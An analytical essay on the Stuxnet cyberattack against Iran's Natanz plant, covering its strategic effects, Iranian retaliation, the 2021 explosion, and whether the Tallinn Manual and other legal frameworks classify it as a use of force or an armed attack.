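For example, suppose a government values a weapon at 100 and loses 30 to sanctions. It will carry on as long as it thinks its engineers have more than a 30 per cent chance of succeeding. It first puts that chance at 50 per cent, then runs a trial that good engineers would fail one time in five and bad ones four times in five. If the trial fails, its estimate falls to 20 per cent and it gives up.

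Now suppose the government suspects that a saboteur ruins half of the trials that would otherwise have worked. Good engineers would then fail 60 per cent of the time and bad ones 90 per cent, so the government learns much less from a failure. Its estimate falls only to 40 per cent, and it carries on. If it were certain that someone sabotaged every trial, it would learn nothing from a failure. The saboteur still has a reason to continue. If the sabotage stops, more trials will succeed and encourage the government, which will go on blaming any failures on sabotage.

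The model implies that this kind of attack loses much of its value once it is discovered. Vićić and colleagues point to North Korea, where Kim Jong-un reportedly ordered an investigation into American sabotage after missile failures and publicly honoured his missile scientists. This is a weak test of the model because nobody has established that the United States sabotaged the missiles.

They also suggest that Stuxnet helped bring Iran to the negotiations that produced the 2015 nuclear deal, though they admit that nobody can know what would have happened without it. The timing only weakly supports this. They say that Iran had shown little interest in negotiating limits before 2007, but it had suspended enrichment during talks with European governments earlier in the decade. Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium also kept growing, which hardly suggests self-doubt. The oil and banking sanctions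 of 2012 and the election of President Hassan Rouhani in 2013 are more obvious reasons for the deal. The model shows how self-doubt could have mattered, but there is little evidence that it changed Iran's policy.

### Did deniability keep the peace?

Once the code was public, the sponsors could hide only their identity. The political scientist Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that rivals use such secrecy to keep a conflict limited. As H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* explains, a state that intervenes covertly hides its action from publics and politicians who might demand escalation. Hudson Institute's *Secret Wars*, a review of the book, adds that a victim that detects the intervention and keeps quiet also signals restraint, since it avoids committing itself to open confrontation.

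Carson's examples include the Korean War. American intelligence detected Soviet pilots fighting in it, but the US government kept Moscow's secret for about half a century, according to a review in Lawfare.

A state can protect an adversary's dignity without fully denying responsibility for an attack. *#SorryNotSorry*, a study of how governments respond to accusations of cyberattacks, finds that the accused usually neither confirm nor deny responsibility. This ambiguity helps keep a crisis stable while leaving open the possibility that they carried out the attack. American officials' hints about Iran's centrifuge troubles fit this pattern.

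Iran's first reaction fits Carson's argument fairly well. Iran denied that the worm had hit its enrichment plants, then said it had found and contained it. It also set up a military cyber command, and the general in charge of civil defence promised to fight the country's enemies online. But in June 2012, two years after the worm's discovery, Sanger still found "scant evidence" that Iran had begun to strike back.

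There are other explanations for this restraint. Admitting serious damage would have embarrassed the government, and in 2010 Iran may have lacked the means to retaliate in kind. It also had no proof of who was responsible. Iran didn't keep the secret completely, either. D'Ascanio reproduces Salehi's statement of November 2010 that "Westerners" had sent a virus. Poznansky and Perkoski warn that outsiders can't tell whether a victim is ignorant or only pretending to be.

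Carson's theory was also built for limited wars in which outside great powers hold back some of their strength, as Shulsky (2019) explains in *Secret Wars*. The United States and Iran were not fighting such a war, and Carson says his theory is no "master cause" of secrecy. Deniability probably made it easier for Iran not to respond publicly, but the record doesn't show that Iran would have gone to war without it.

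### Saudi Aramco and the American banks

On 15 August 2012, malware known as Shamoon erased the data on about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, but oil production continued. A group calling itself the Cutting Sword of Justice claimed responsibility, citing Saudi policy in Syria, Bahrain and other countries. American officials blamed Iran.

The following month, attackers began repeatedly flooding the websites of large American banks with traffic, so that customers could not log in. A group called the Izz ad-Din al-Qassam Cyber Fighters said it was protesting against an online film that insulted the Prophet Muhammad. In 2016 US prosecutors charged seven Iranians who worked for two companies that had contracts with the Iranian government, including the Revolutionary Guards. The prosecutors said the campaign had started on a small scale in December 2011 and had disrupted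 banks on 176 days. Iran denied any involvement.

The best evidence that these attacks were retaliation is a National Security Agency briefing from April 2013, which the *Intercept* published in 2015. According to the briefing, intercepted communications indicated that the bank attacks were a response to Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector. The timing also fits, since both the Aramco attack and the heavier phase of the bank campaign came within four months of Sanger's article.

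But "Western activities" could also include the killing of Iranian nuclear scientists, which Iran blamed on Israel and the United States. The sanctions are another plausible motive. By the summer of 2012 they had cut Iranian banks off from much of the world's payment system and shut Iran out of the European oil market, so banks and a rival oil producer were natural targets. The Aramco attack also resembled Stuxnet less than it resembled the April 2012 malware attack that wiped computers in Iran's own oil industry. The same NSA briefing said that Iran had shown it could learn from such attacks.

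The bank campaign began in December 2011, before Sanger's article appeared, so it is hard to argue that the article provoked it, though it could have prompted Iran to step up the attacks. Iran was probably retaliating against a wider campaign of pressure that included Stuxnet. It also acted deniably, through groups with invented names, and neither government treated the exchange as a war.

Scholars disagree about whether that counts as stability. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) describes two decades of growing cyber aggression as a ratchet, and its list of destructive attacks starts with Stuxnet and includes Iran's attacks on the banks. The order of events doesn't prove that each attack caused the next. But if Iran disrupted commercial banks in response to a hidden attack on a uranium plant, private companies suffered some of the consequences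 of the secrecy.

### The worm outside Iran

The worm also reached computers in India, Indonesia, China, Germany, the United States and many other countries, partly because of its design. The more widely it spread, the better its chance of reaching a memory stick that would carry it to the right controller, according to the Institute for Science and International Security report that D'Ascanio reprints. But each new infection also gave an antivirus company another chance to find it.

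The developers had included hardware checks that protected other factories and had set the worm to stop spreading on 24 June 2012. Physical harm outside Iran was therefore slight, although thousands of owners had to clean their computers.

The political scientist Joshua Rovner has used the case to argue that officials need not fear extensive and lasting collateral damage from cyber operations. A reply in War on the Rocks objects that many cyber operations stay secret, so incomplete data can mislead. It also argues that Stuxnet was probably exceptional because of its safeguards, and cites a reported American spying operation that accidentally cut off Syria's internet in 2012. The reply is persuasive on this point, because we can't infer from one carefully built worm how much damage a careless one would do.

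Exposure also let others copy the worm's methods. One of the Windows flaws it exploited let a memory stick infect a computer as soon as someone viewed the stick's contents. Criminals were using the flaw within weeks, and Kaspersky found that it was still among the most commonly exploited in 2016, six years after Microsoft fixed it.

Attacks on industrial controllers took longer to appear. In December 2016 malware called Industroyer cut power in part of Kyiv, and in 2017 another program, Triton, interfered with safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. Their developers wrote new code for different equipment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Conflict After Stuxnet* suggests that the worm's widest effect was to expand attackers' sense of what was possible, but concedes that this is hard to measure. Some attackers might have had the idea anyway, since an American government test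 had used computer commands to wreck a large generator in 2007, and footage of it aired on television that year.

### The explosion of April 2021

On 11 April 2021 a bomb destroyed the protected power supply at Natanz. The blackout damaged centrifuges, several thousand of them according to a senior Iranian parliamentary researcher. American and Israeli officials first described the incident as a cyberattack, but later reports concluded that someone had planted a bomb. Iran said saboteurs had hidden about 300 pounds of explosives in equipment sent abroad for repair. It blamed Israel, which refused to confirm responsibility.

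The damage was greater and more sudden than any Stuxnet is known to have caused, but Iran recovered almost fully within seven months. By 13 November, the International Atomic Energy Agency found that Iran was feeding uranium into 28 of the 31 cascades of first-generation centrifuges installed at the site.

Iran responded with open defiance. Within days it raised its highest enrichment level from 20 per cent to 60, much closer to weapons grade. It also restricted inspectors' access to Natanz, citing security. Iran and the United States were then holding indirect talks in Vienna on restoring the 2015 deal, from which Donald Trump had withdrawn in 2018. Foreign Minister Mohammad Javad Zarif told lawmakers that "this cowardly act will strengthen our position in the talks" and promised more advanced centrifuges.

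| | Stuxnet | Explosion of April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| What the attackers hid | The sabotage itself until 2010, and their identity | Their identity only |
| Damage | About 1,000 centrifuges, spread over months | The power supply, and reportedly thousands of centrifuges at once |
| Effect on production | Total output kept rising | A sharp interruption, with most cascades running again within seven months |
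| Iran's first response | Confusion and internal blame | Higher enrichment and less access for inspectors |

Vićić and colleagues read this contrast as support for their model, since a government that expects sabotage no longer blames its engineers. By 2021 Iranian officials were quick to suspect sabotage, and one called the blackout "very suspicious" almost at once. The contrast also fits Carson's argument, because a highly visible explosion puts more pressure on a government to respond.

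But the comparison can't separate the effect of the weapon from that of the circumstances. Iran was already moving toward higher enrichment before the bomb went off. Its parliament had ordered enrichment to 20 per cent in December 2020, after the assassination of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. Iran had first enriched to that level in February 2010, when Stuxnet was still secret, so it evidently didn't need a visible attack to respond to. The explosion probably gave it an occasion and a justification for going further.

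Code has an advantage over explosives as long as the victim doesn't recognise an attack. Once the victim expects sabotage, most of that advantage disappears, and explosives can do more damage. *A sliding scale of secrecy*, a study of cyberattacks between Iran and Israel in 2020 and 2021, finds that governments discuss such operations more openly than before.

Open force has not resolved the dispute over Iran's nuclear program either. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites and did far more physical damage than Stuxnet had. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, afterwards refused to stop enrichment, and the two countries attacked Iran again in 2026.

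### Why a hidden act cannot deter

Deterring a government means persuading it not to do something by threatening to punish it. The government must know what conduct will be punished, believe that it can avoid punishment by holding back, and have some idea who is making the threat. It learns none of this from a centrifuge that seems to fail because of a bad bearing. The sabotage may slow the project or, in Vićić and colleagues' model, make it look hopeless, but it doesn't convey a threat.

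An attacker can give up some secrecy to make a threat, since deterrence depends on what the victim learns. Poznansky and Perkoski suggest privately telling the victim who was responsible, which shows what the attacker can do and lets the victim back down without public humiliation. Suspicion may be enough if the victim notices that the same conduct is always followed by an attack.

The United States faced this problem with Nitro Zeus, a plan to disable Iran's communications and parts of its power grid if diplomacy failed and war followed. The plan depended on implants that American operators would place in Iranian networks in advance. The public learned of it only in 2016, through Alex Gibney's documentary *Zero Days* and reporting in the *New York Times*. As long as Iran knew nothing about the implants, they could not influence its decisions. A specific warning might have deterred Iran,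 but it would also have helped Iranian engineers find the implants.

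## Whether Stuxnet was a use of force

Hidden implants like those of Nitro Zeus are probably not threats of force under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, because a threat has to be communicated. Damaging another state's centrifuges, as Stuxnet did, is more serious, but no court has ruled on whether Stuxnet was a use of force. The best-known answer comes from the Tallinn Manual.

### Who wrote the Tallinn Manual

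In 2007 attackers, most of them working from Russian territory, flooded the networks of Estonia's government, banks and news organisations during a dispute over a Soviet war memorial. Estonia had belonged to NATO for three years, and its allies needed to know whether this was an attack that obliged them to help. Schmitt and Pakkam recall in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (2024) that government lawyers had no ready answer. More cyberattacks accompanied Russia's war with Georgia in 2008. The following year the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), based in Tallinn, started a project to work out how existing law applied to such operations. Stuxnet came to light while the project was under way.

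Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College, directed the project. He and the centre brought together lawyers who had worked on cyber operations, academics who specialised in the law on the use of force and the law of armed conflict, and a few technical experts. By his count, the group had twenty members. NATO's Allied Command Transformation, US Cyber Command and the International Committee of the Red Cross sent observers, who joined in the discussion and drafting but had no vote.

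NATO CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013) contains 95 rules. Its expert group adopted a rule only if all members agreed that it described existing law. Where states had done or said too little to settle a point, the experts wrote the rule broadly and recorded their disagreements in the commentary beneath it. They acknowledged that not every statement in the manual is an incontrovertible account of the law.

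The wording of the commentary shows how divided the experts were. Jensen, who sat in both the first group and its successor, explains in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* that "some of the Experts" usually means several people or a small minority, and "a few" means one or two. If the experts only "acknowledged" a view, none of them held it.

Critics complained that the first group was too Western. Every listed member worked for an institution in North America, Europe or Australia. The group also regularly consulted the military manuals of Canada, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, and some members had helped to write them.

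The second edition, *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, appeared in 2017. Its nineteen experts included people from China, Japan, Thailand and Belarus, and the Dutch government arranged meetings where more than fifty states could comment on drafts. But this did little to answer the criticism on force. According to the manual's introduction, the rules kept from 2013 represent the views of the first group, and Schmitt and Pakkam confirm that the second group made no substantive change to the rules on force.

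A third edition of the Tallinn Manual is in progress. CCDCOE has invited experts around the world to suggest revisions in light of what states have been doing. Schmitt, who is directing the work again, said in a University of Reading announcement that states were now taking their own positions.

The *Tallinn Manual* does not bind governments. Its experts wrote in a private capacity, and CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual* page says the book represents neither NATO nor any state. The International Court of Justice may use the writings of leading scholars only as a subsidiary guide to what the law is. Schmitt told The Washington Times (2013) that "States make law, not scholars." The experts' unanimity about Stuxnet is good evidence of what mostly Western specialists thought, but weaker evidence of what governments would accept.

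### Instrument, target or effects

In April 2010 General Keith Alexander, soon to be the first head of US Cyber Command, told the Senate that governments had not agreed on exactly what counts as a use of force, whether by computer or any other means. Andrew Foltz, a US Air Force lawyer, quotes this testimony in his paper *Stuxnet, "Schmitt Analysis," and the Cyber "Use of Force" Debate* (2012). Lawyers have mainly proposed to identify a use of force by the instrument a state uses, the target it chooses or the effects it causes.

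Under the traditional instrument test, armed force is forbidden, while economic and political pressure is not. *Stuxnet, Schmitt Analysis, and the Cyber "Use-of-Force" Debate* (Foltz, 2012) explains that the Charter's drafters knew states cared most about consequences, but thought consequences too subjective to serve as a rule. "Force" was a convenient shorthand for the methods that usually kill and destroy. The test is easy to apply to tanks and bombs. If it were applied strictly to software, however, a state could wreck a factory by sending the wrong commands to its motors, and this would not count as a use of force.

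The International Court of Justice has interpreted the use of force broadly enough to include arming and training the contras. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, it said that the UN Charter's rules on force apply whatever weapons a state uses. The Tallinn experts relied on that opinion when they concluded that the prohibition on force covers cyber operations.

Under the target test, a state uses force as soon as it penetrates systems that another state can't do without, such as power stations or air traffic control. Its supporters argue that the possible consequences are too grave to wait for. If the Natanz plant counted as vital, the beacon would have been a use of force even before the worm interfered with any centrifuges. Foltz objects that governments would disagree about which systems are vital, and that the test would treat ordinary spying as force.

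Under the effects test, whether an operation is a use of force depends on the harm it does. Foltz reports that American policymakers and officers generally prefer this test because it is fairly simple to apply. In a narrower version, damage counts only if physical attack was previously the only way a state could cause it. Stuxnet might not be a use of force under that version, because defective parts can also ruin centrifuges, and the CIA had tried to slip such parts into Iran's supply chain.

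### Scale, effects and the eight factors

The Tallinn Manual judges whether a cyber operation is a use of force by its effects. Under Rule 11, the operation qualifies if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional operation that would be a use of force. The manual takes the phrase "scale and effects" from the Nicaragua judgment's test for armed attacks and uses it to separate uses of force from acts that are not force. Rule 10 restates the Charter's prohibition. In the 2017 edition, the prohibition is Rule 68 and the definition is Rule 69.

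The comparison works well when a cyber operation has an obvious conventional counterpart. The Court held that arming and training guerrillas was a use of force but that funding them was not. Giving hackers malware and training them to use it against another state is therefore a use of force, but giving them money for an attack is not. Spreading discouraging stories about a country's economy is not a use of force in a newspaper, so it isn't one online either. If an operation has no counterpart, however, comparing it with an undefined category is of little help to a lawyer.

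The experts wrote that acts that injure or kill people, or damage or destroy objects, are "unambiguously uses of force". Schmitt's 2014 article *The Law of Cyber Warfare* says they excluded only trivial harm. They could not agree on a clear threshold for operations that cause no physical harm, so they adopted an approach that Schmitt had proposed in 1999, in which a lawyer considers eight factors to predict how states would classify an operation.

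| Factor | What makes states more likely to see a use of force |
|---|---|
| Severity | Physical harm, or serious consequences for critical national interests |
| Immediacy | Consequences that follow quickly and leave little time to negotiate or limit them |
| Directness | A short chain of cause and effect |
| Invasiveness | Entry into a secure system, especially one belonging to a particular state |
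| Measurability | Harm that a government can identify and count |
| Military character | A connection with military operations |
| State involvement | A close and clear link between a state and the operation |
| Presumptive legality | Little resemblance to acts that the law generally permits, such as spying, propaganda and economic pressure |

The experts stressed that these factors influence states' judgments but are not legal criteria. A government might also consider other factors, such as the attacker's record, the political climate, or whether the operation looked like the start of a military campaign. Governments would weigh the factors together, so a highly invasive operation that only takes a service offline temporarily would probably not count as a use of force.

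Severity is the only factor that can by itself determine whether an operation is a use of force. The other seven help predict how states would judge a doubtful case, and the experts did not consider broken machinery doubtful. A time bomb with a month-long fuse is still a use of force, so it would be odd to exempt slow-acting code that did the same damage.

The American government took nearly the same position less than four months after Sanger's article. On 18 September 2012 Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told a Cyber Command conference that cyber activities that proximately cause "death, injury, or significant destruction would likely be viewed as a use of force." He thought it common sense to treat a cyberattack like a bomb or a missile if it did the same kind of physical damage. His examples were triggering a meltdown at a nuclear plant, opening a dam above a populated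 area and disabling air traffic control.

Schmitt (2012) compares Koh's speech with the Manual in *International Law in Cyberspace*. He notes that other government departments had cleared the text, so Koh was not just giving his own opinion. Schmitt also notes that Koh was a little more cautious than the experts. Koh said "likely" where they had said "unambiguously", and he wanted to consider the context, the attacker, the target and location, and the intent. He also referred to "significant" destruction, while the experts excluded only trivial damage. Destroying a thousand centrifuges would be significant on any ordinary reading. If the press accounts are right, the United States had already carried out an operation against Iran that its own legal adviser would probably have classified as a use of force.

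### What the experts found

The experts mention Stuxnet briefly in the Manual's commentary on Rule 10, while discussing prohibited intervention. They give the worm as an example of a cyber operation that amounts to a use of force, and add that such operations are also prohibited intervention because all force is coercive. Schmitt writes more precisely that the experts agreed the damage to Iran's nuclear facilities crossed the use-of-force threshold.

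He adds in a footnote that Stuxnet would be unlawful only if a state launched it without a legal justification, such as anticipatory self-defence. The experts classified what happened at Natanz without deciding whether the attackers had such a justification, much as a court can find that one man hit another before deciding whether he was defending himself.

The Washington Times began its report of 24 March 2013 by saying that, according to the Manual, the sabotage was an act of force and "likely illegal under international law". It quoted Schmitt on the exception for self-defence and mentioned that some lawyers extend the exception to imminent attacks. But it presented this as background, without explaining that the finding of illegality depended on whether the exception applied. The experts did not declare Stuxnet illegal outright, and they disagreed about whether it was an armed attack.

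The experts' finding that Stuxnet was a use of force depends on the worm having broken centrifuges, and the evidence for that is circumstantial, as Barzashka has argued. If a bad batch of parts caused the 2009 losses, the experts' reason for the finding no longer holds. The number of centrifuges broken matters much less, and whether Iran lost three weeks or two years makes no difference here, because even a few hundred wrecked centrifuges would be well above trivial damage.

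### Foltz's analysis of the case

Foltz accepted that the damage made Stuxnet a use of force but wanted to see what the other factors would add. He used the seven factors in Schmitt's 1999 article, where military character is not on the list and the last two are called "responsibility" and "presumptive legitimacy". He wrote before Sanger's account appeared, when most speculation about the attacker pointed to Israel, possibly with American or German help.

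On severity, he found that Stuxnet had physically damaged something Iran considered critical, and he accepted estimates that the nuclear programme had lost several years. The inspectors' figures support a much shorter delay, so the delay adds little to his case. He also noted that the damage was fairly minor and confined, and that the worm posed no apparent risk to people.

Immediacy, however, weighed against calling Stuxnet a use of force. The attack came in at least three waves over ten months, and each infection seems to have taken weeks or months to do damage. Foltz thought this gave Iran enough time to limit the harm and seek a peaceful settlement. That is hard to accept for the period before June 2010, because Iran could not negotiate over an attack it mistook for bad engineering. Slow harm is less alarming when the victim has a chance to respond, but Stuxnet's slowness did not give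 Iran that chance.

He thought the worm had directly caused the centrifuges to break. The operation was also very invasive, because it crossed borders and reached air-gapped computers. But he pointed out that it would have been just as invasive if it had only collected information, and few states would have called that force. Invasiveness therefore can't distinguish the worm from the beacon that preceded it.

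Foltz thought the consequences were measurable even allowing for the centrifuges' high failure rate. This seems too confident, because outsiders can't clearly separate the worm's damage from ordinary breakdowns. Measurability gives at most weak support for calling Stuxnet a use of force, partly because the attackers made the damage harder to count by hiding its cause.

States have no custom of accepting damage to one another's nuclear plants, so Foltz found no presumption that the operation was legitimate. He wondered whether Iran's conduct should matter, since it was running centrifuges in defiance of the Security Council. Other states could also lawfully seize and destroy Iranian nuclear material outside Iran. He admitted that these points bear more on whether force was lawful than on whether it was force. Permission to seize material abroad also does not obviously extend to breaking centrifuges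 inside Iran.

The worm's purpose and design suggested that a state was involved, but in early 2012 Foltz could not rule out Iranian dissidents working with freelance hackers. If they were responsible, Article 2(4) would not have applied, because it binds only states. The evidence that the United States and Israel created the worm is much stronger now.

He did not apply the factor of military character, which gives a mixed result. The US National Security Agency, which helped write the worm, is part of the Defense Department, and a general helped propose the operation. But the target was a plant that Iran described as civilian.

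Foltz concluded that most states would call Stuxnet a use of force, but he also found several places where Schmitt's framework gives no clear answer. Schmitt had assigned no fixed weights to its factors, and he told Foltz that it was better suited to studying an attack afterwards than to judging one in progress. A lawyer also needs to know that a state was responsible before the analysis has much practical use. Foltz argued that by then there would probably be better evidence, such as the state's motive and intent. The framework also doesn't account for a victim that makes no complaint.

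His most important doubt is about severity. If that factor alone can decide the result, the other six may matter very little, and the framework becomes essentially a test of effects. To show this, he imagined that Stuxnet had set Iran back just as far by making the centrifuges inefficient or stopping them without damage. Every factor except severity would be much the same, yet he thought it debatable whether states would call the operation a use of force.

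He also proposed an extra factor, whether the attacker appears to follow the laws of war, and expected states to be more willing to see force when it does. Stuxnet's developers had taken care to spare other factories, which suggested to him that they were trying to comply with international humanitarian law and regarded the operation as the equivalent of an armed attack. This is the least convincing part of his paper. A worm that crashed factories around the world would have been found sooner, so the safeguards also helped keep the operation secret. And if states followed his suggestion, they would be more likely to accuse a careful attacker of using force than a reckless one.

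### Changing one fact at a time

The three tests give different results when one fact about Natanz changes. The results in the table are based on a strict application of the instrument test and the assumption that the plant was a vital interest.

| Case | Instrument test | Target test | Effects test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet as reported | No force | Force | Force |
| Rotors slow down but none breaks | No force | Force | Unclear |
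| False data spoils the product | No force | Force | Unclear |
| One centrifuge breaks | No force | Force | Probably no force |
| A smuggled bomb causes the same loss | Force | Force | Force |

Only the bomb counts as a use of force under the instrument test, while every version does under the target test. The effects test is the only one that distinguishes between the four versions that use code, although it leaves two of them unclear.

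If every rotor had survived Stuxnet's commands to slow down, the plant would have lost some production. The experts said that mere inconvenience is never force and physical harm always is, and lost production falls somewhere between the two. In that middle range, they thought an operation was more likely to count as force the more its consequences affected critical national interests. A brief interruption every couple of months would hardly affect those interests. If Iran had been unable to run any centrifuges for two years, many governments would probably have called it force, but Rule 11 doesn't define the point at which lost production becomes force.

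This version isn't far from what may have happened, since Langner thinks many machines survived the first run. If all of them had survived, a lawyer who looked only at the damage would classify the act differently because Iran's rotors were stronger than expected, even though the attackers had sent the same code for the same purpose. Firing a missile at a factory, however, is a use of force even if it misses. Australia, in a position quoted by Schmitt and Pakkam, avoids this problem by considering the consequences that the attacker could reasonably have expected. Koh's approach could avoid it too, because it includes intent.

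Suppose the code had left the centrifuges alone and falsified the plant's measurements, so that technicians mixed enriched uranium back into depleted gas. Iran could enrich the uranium again, so it would lose months of work but little material. The case resembles broken machinery if the mixing counts as damage to an object, or the slowed rotors if it counts only as wasted effort. The causal chain is also longer, because Iran's own staff would do the mixing.

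If the attackers had corrupted only the plant's records, the case for calling it a use of force would be even weaker. Schmitt suggested in 2014 that states might one day treat the destruction of data like physical destruction, but only where it severely disrupts society, the economy or government. The records of one enrichment plant would not obviously qualify. An attacker who wants to stay below the threshold therefore has a reason to spoil results and leave the equipment intact.

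If sabotage had broken only one centrifuge at Natanz, the loss would have been impossible to notice. The plant had more than 8,000 centrifuges, and at a failure rate of ten per cent a year it would have lost more than two a day without any sabotage. Koh's standard of "significant destruction" would exclude the loss of one machine. The experts' wording is less clear, because a ruined centrifuge is literally a destroyed object, but losing one is probably trivial for a plant of that size. The experts gave no number at which damage stops being trivial.

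Most governments would call a missile strike a use of force even if it destroyed only one centrifuge, because a missile crosses the border, can kill people and may be the first of many. Even lawyers who judge force by its effects would probably take some account of the weapon used.

The best argument for the experts' finding is a comparison with a bomb. If agents had hidden explosives in the plant and destroyed the same thousand machines, nobody would seriously deny that this was force. Iran would have had the same wreckage to clear away and the same machines to replace, so anyone who says Stuxnet was not force has to explain what difference the explosives make. Explosives would have put people nearby in more danger, but that can't be the whole answer, since blowing up an empty warehouse in another country is also a use of force.

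### Objections to an effects test

Foltz considers the drafters' worry about subjectivity still relevant to an effects test. A government with powerful cyber forces may want a high threshold, while one that depends on vulnerable networks may want a low one. This objection is much weaker against the part of the test that covers Stuxnet, because whether a rotor has broken is a matter of fact, whereas governments may disagree about how badly an economy has suffered. Schmitt also designed his factors to keep the link with the Charter by measuring how closely an operation resembles armed force rather than economic or political pressure.

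An effects test can also leave planners unsure how the law will classify an operation until it is over. Judging the operation by its expected consequences solves part of this problem. Stuxnet's developers had tested it on real centrifuges, and its purpose was to make machines fail, so they could not plausibly have been surprised by the damage. An operation would be harder to judge if it was meant only to slow a plant down but accidentally wrecked the machinery.

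James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, objected in 2013 that the experts were "writing way ahead of practice". He told The Washington Times that there had been too little conflict in cyberspace for states to develop the norms needed to interpret the law. He added that a cyberattack would generally not be an act of force, and gave the attacks on Estonia as an example. Those attacks disabled networks without breaking anything physical, so his point is compatible with the experts' view of Stuxnet.

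In three UN reports, from 2013, 2015 and 2021, groups of government experts that included all five permanent members of the Security Council accepted that the Charter applies to cyber operations. Schmitt and Pakkam found that every state that had addressed the threshold, including Germany, the Netherlands, Australia and the United States, judged it by consequences. They also found wide agreement that substantial harm to people or extensive damage to objects is enough, and they found no state that disagreed. This supports the finding about Natanz better than anything available in 2013, though "extensive" damage is a stricter standard than the experts set. Damage to a thousand centrifuges would probably meet it, though damage to a single centrifuge would not.

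Other critics think the test is too narrow if it depends on physical damage, because a state could ruin a banking system without damaging any machines. The experts acknowledged that some might treat a massive cyber operation that crippled an economy as force, even though economic pressure is normally lawful. Schmitt expected the threshold to fall as states came to depend more on their networks. He thought they might begin to presume force whenever someone attacked critical infrastructure or military systems, even without destroying anything, and leave the attacker to prove otherwise. Under such a rule, slowing the rotors, and perhaps spoiling the uranium, would be much easier to classify as force.

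## Whether Stuxnet was also an armed attack

If Stuxnet was a use of force, its sponsors broke the UN Charter unless they had a justification. On the prevailing view, however, Iran could lawfully have responded with force only if the sabotage was also an armed attack under Article 51. Otherwise, a forcible response, whether by missile or worm, would itself have violated the Charter. Schmitt argues that states need a clear standard for armed attacks even more than for uses of force, because a government that misjudges how its victim will classify an operation may provoke a military response.

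### What the Court has said

The International Court of Justice has given little guidance on where the threshold for an armed attack lies. In its Nicaragua judgment, it contrasted armed attacks with a "mere frontier incident" but didn't say how to measure gravity. Critics such as the Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein would exclude only inconsequential acts from the definition of armed attack.

The Court returned to the question in 2003, in the Oil Platforms case between Iran and the United States. American forces had attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Gulf in 1987 and 1988, after a missile struck an American-flagged tanker and a mine badly damaged an American frigate. The United States claimed self-defence. The Court did not rule out that mining a single military vessel could be an armed attack, but it found the evidence that Iran had laid the mine inconclusive and rejected the American claim.

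One damaged ship might therefore be enough, although a warship carries a crew and belongs to the armed forces. NATO CCDCOE's manual paraphrases the Court more broadly, as referring to "a single military platform or installation". Natanz is an installation, but Iran described it as civilian.

### Agreement on damage, disagreement on centrifuges

The Tallinn experts found no cyber incident up to 2012 that the international community had clearly and publicly called an armed attack. They agreed that the 2007 operations against Estonia were not armed attacks, but NATO CCDCOE's manual describes Stuxnet as "a closer case". Some members, which in the manual's usage may mean only a small minority, thought the damage to the centrifuges reached the threshold, unless the attackers could claim anticipatory self-defence.

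The commentary doesn't give the other members' reasons. Schmitt told The Washington Times that the group was divided over whether the effects were severe enough. The use of code instead of explosives was probably not the main obstacle, since most of the experts thought an armed attack did not require a weapon.

This division is hard to reconcile with another passage in the same commentary, where the experts said that "any use of force" causing death, injury or property damage is grave enough to be an armed attack. Schmitt reports that they were unanimous. Stuxnet wrecked centrifuges, which are property, so on a literal reading all of the experts should have agreed that it was an armed attack.

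One way to reconcile the two passages is to distinguish the kind of harm from its amount. The experts also wrote that the law is unclear about how much damage an armed attack requires, and Schmitt, after reporting that they were unanimous, says they disagreed about the required degree of harm. Perhaps they all accepted that physical damage could qualify, but some did not think damage to a thousand centrifuges was enough.

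That is probably what happened, but then the experts can't have meant "any" literally. A literal reading also conflicts with the rest of their scheme. They treated all damage that was more than trivial as a use of force, and they held that an armed attack must exceed a use of force in scale and effects. If all such damage were also an armed attack, the armed-attack threshold would matter only for operations that break nothing. Schmitt's sentence about unanimity is therefore weak authority for calling Stuxnet an armed attack. He also says, more carefully, that "significant damage or injury" qualifies, which leaves open whether the loss at Natanz was significant.

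### The American view that there is no gap

The United States avoids this difficulty because it recognises no gap between a use of force and an armed attack. Harold Koh said in a 2012 speech that significant destruction would probably count as force, and that self-defence "potentially applies against any illegal use of force". If the press accounts of Stuxnet are right, his position implies that Iran may have had a right to use force against the United States.

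An American lawyer could reply that Stuxnet was lawful because it was itself an act of self-defence, but the US government has never publicly made that case. The lawyer could also stress the word "potentially", since Iran would still have had to show that force was necessary and proportionate. This second argument might rule out a particular Iranian strike, but the lawyer would be conceding that Stuxnet could have given Iran a right of self-defence.

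Schmitt calls the American position a minority view and expects it to weaken. He argues that it suited a country with overwhelming military power, because weaker states would usually have been unwise to answer American force with their own. Cyber operations give those states a way to do serious damage in return. He expects Washington to realize that a gap between a use of force and an armed attack gives it more freedom to conduct cyber operations without risking a forcible response.

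### Was the damage grave enough?

Marco Roscini of the University of Westminster accepts in *Cyber Operations as Nuclear Counterproliferation Measures* (2014) that Stuxnet would be a use of force if damage to the centrifuges were proven, but "arguably not" an armed attack. He cites Mary Ellen O'Connell's *Cyber Security without Cyber War* (2012), which criticizes treating internet security as a military matter.

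Roscini explained his reasoning in the comments on *Stuxnet an "Act of Force" Against Iran*, a post by the international lawyer Dan Joyner on Arms Control Law. Without a minimum threshold, he wrote, a state could respond militarily to any shot. A reader replied that the worm destroyed equipment just as a bomb would. That is a good reason to call it force, but bombs also differ in how much harm they do, and Roscini pointed out that no nuclear facility had blown up.

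Joyner agreed with Roscini, though he misread Schmitt as saying that Stuxnet was not an armed attack. Schmitt had only reported that opinion was divided. Joyner also warned that a high threshold would apply equally to attacks on the United States. If similar code wrecked machinery in an American plant, the United States would find it just as hard to claim self-defence.

The length of the delay at Natanz matters a good deal to whether Stuxnet was an armed attack, though it made no difference to whether it was a use of force. An expert who believed the press estimates of two years or more had a better reason to call it an armed attack than one who relied on the inspectors' counts, which suggest a delay of weeks to a few months. Iran replaced many of the machines quickly, the plant's output rose, and nobody is known to have been hurt.

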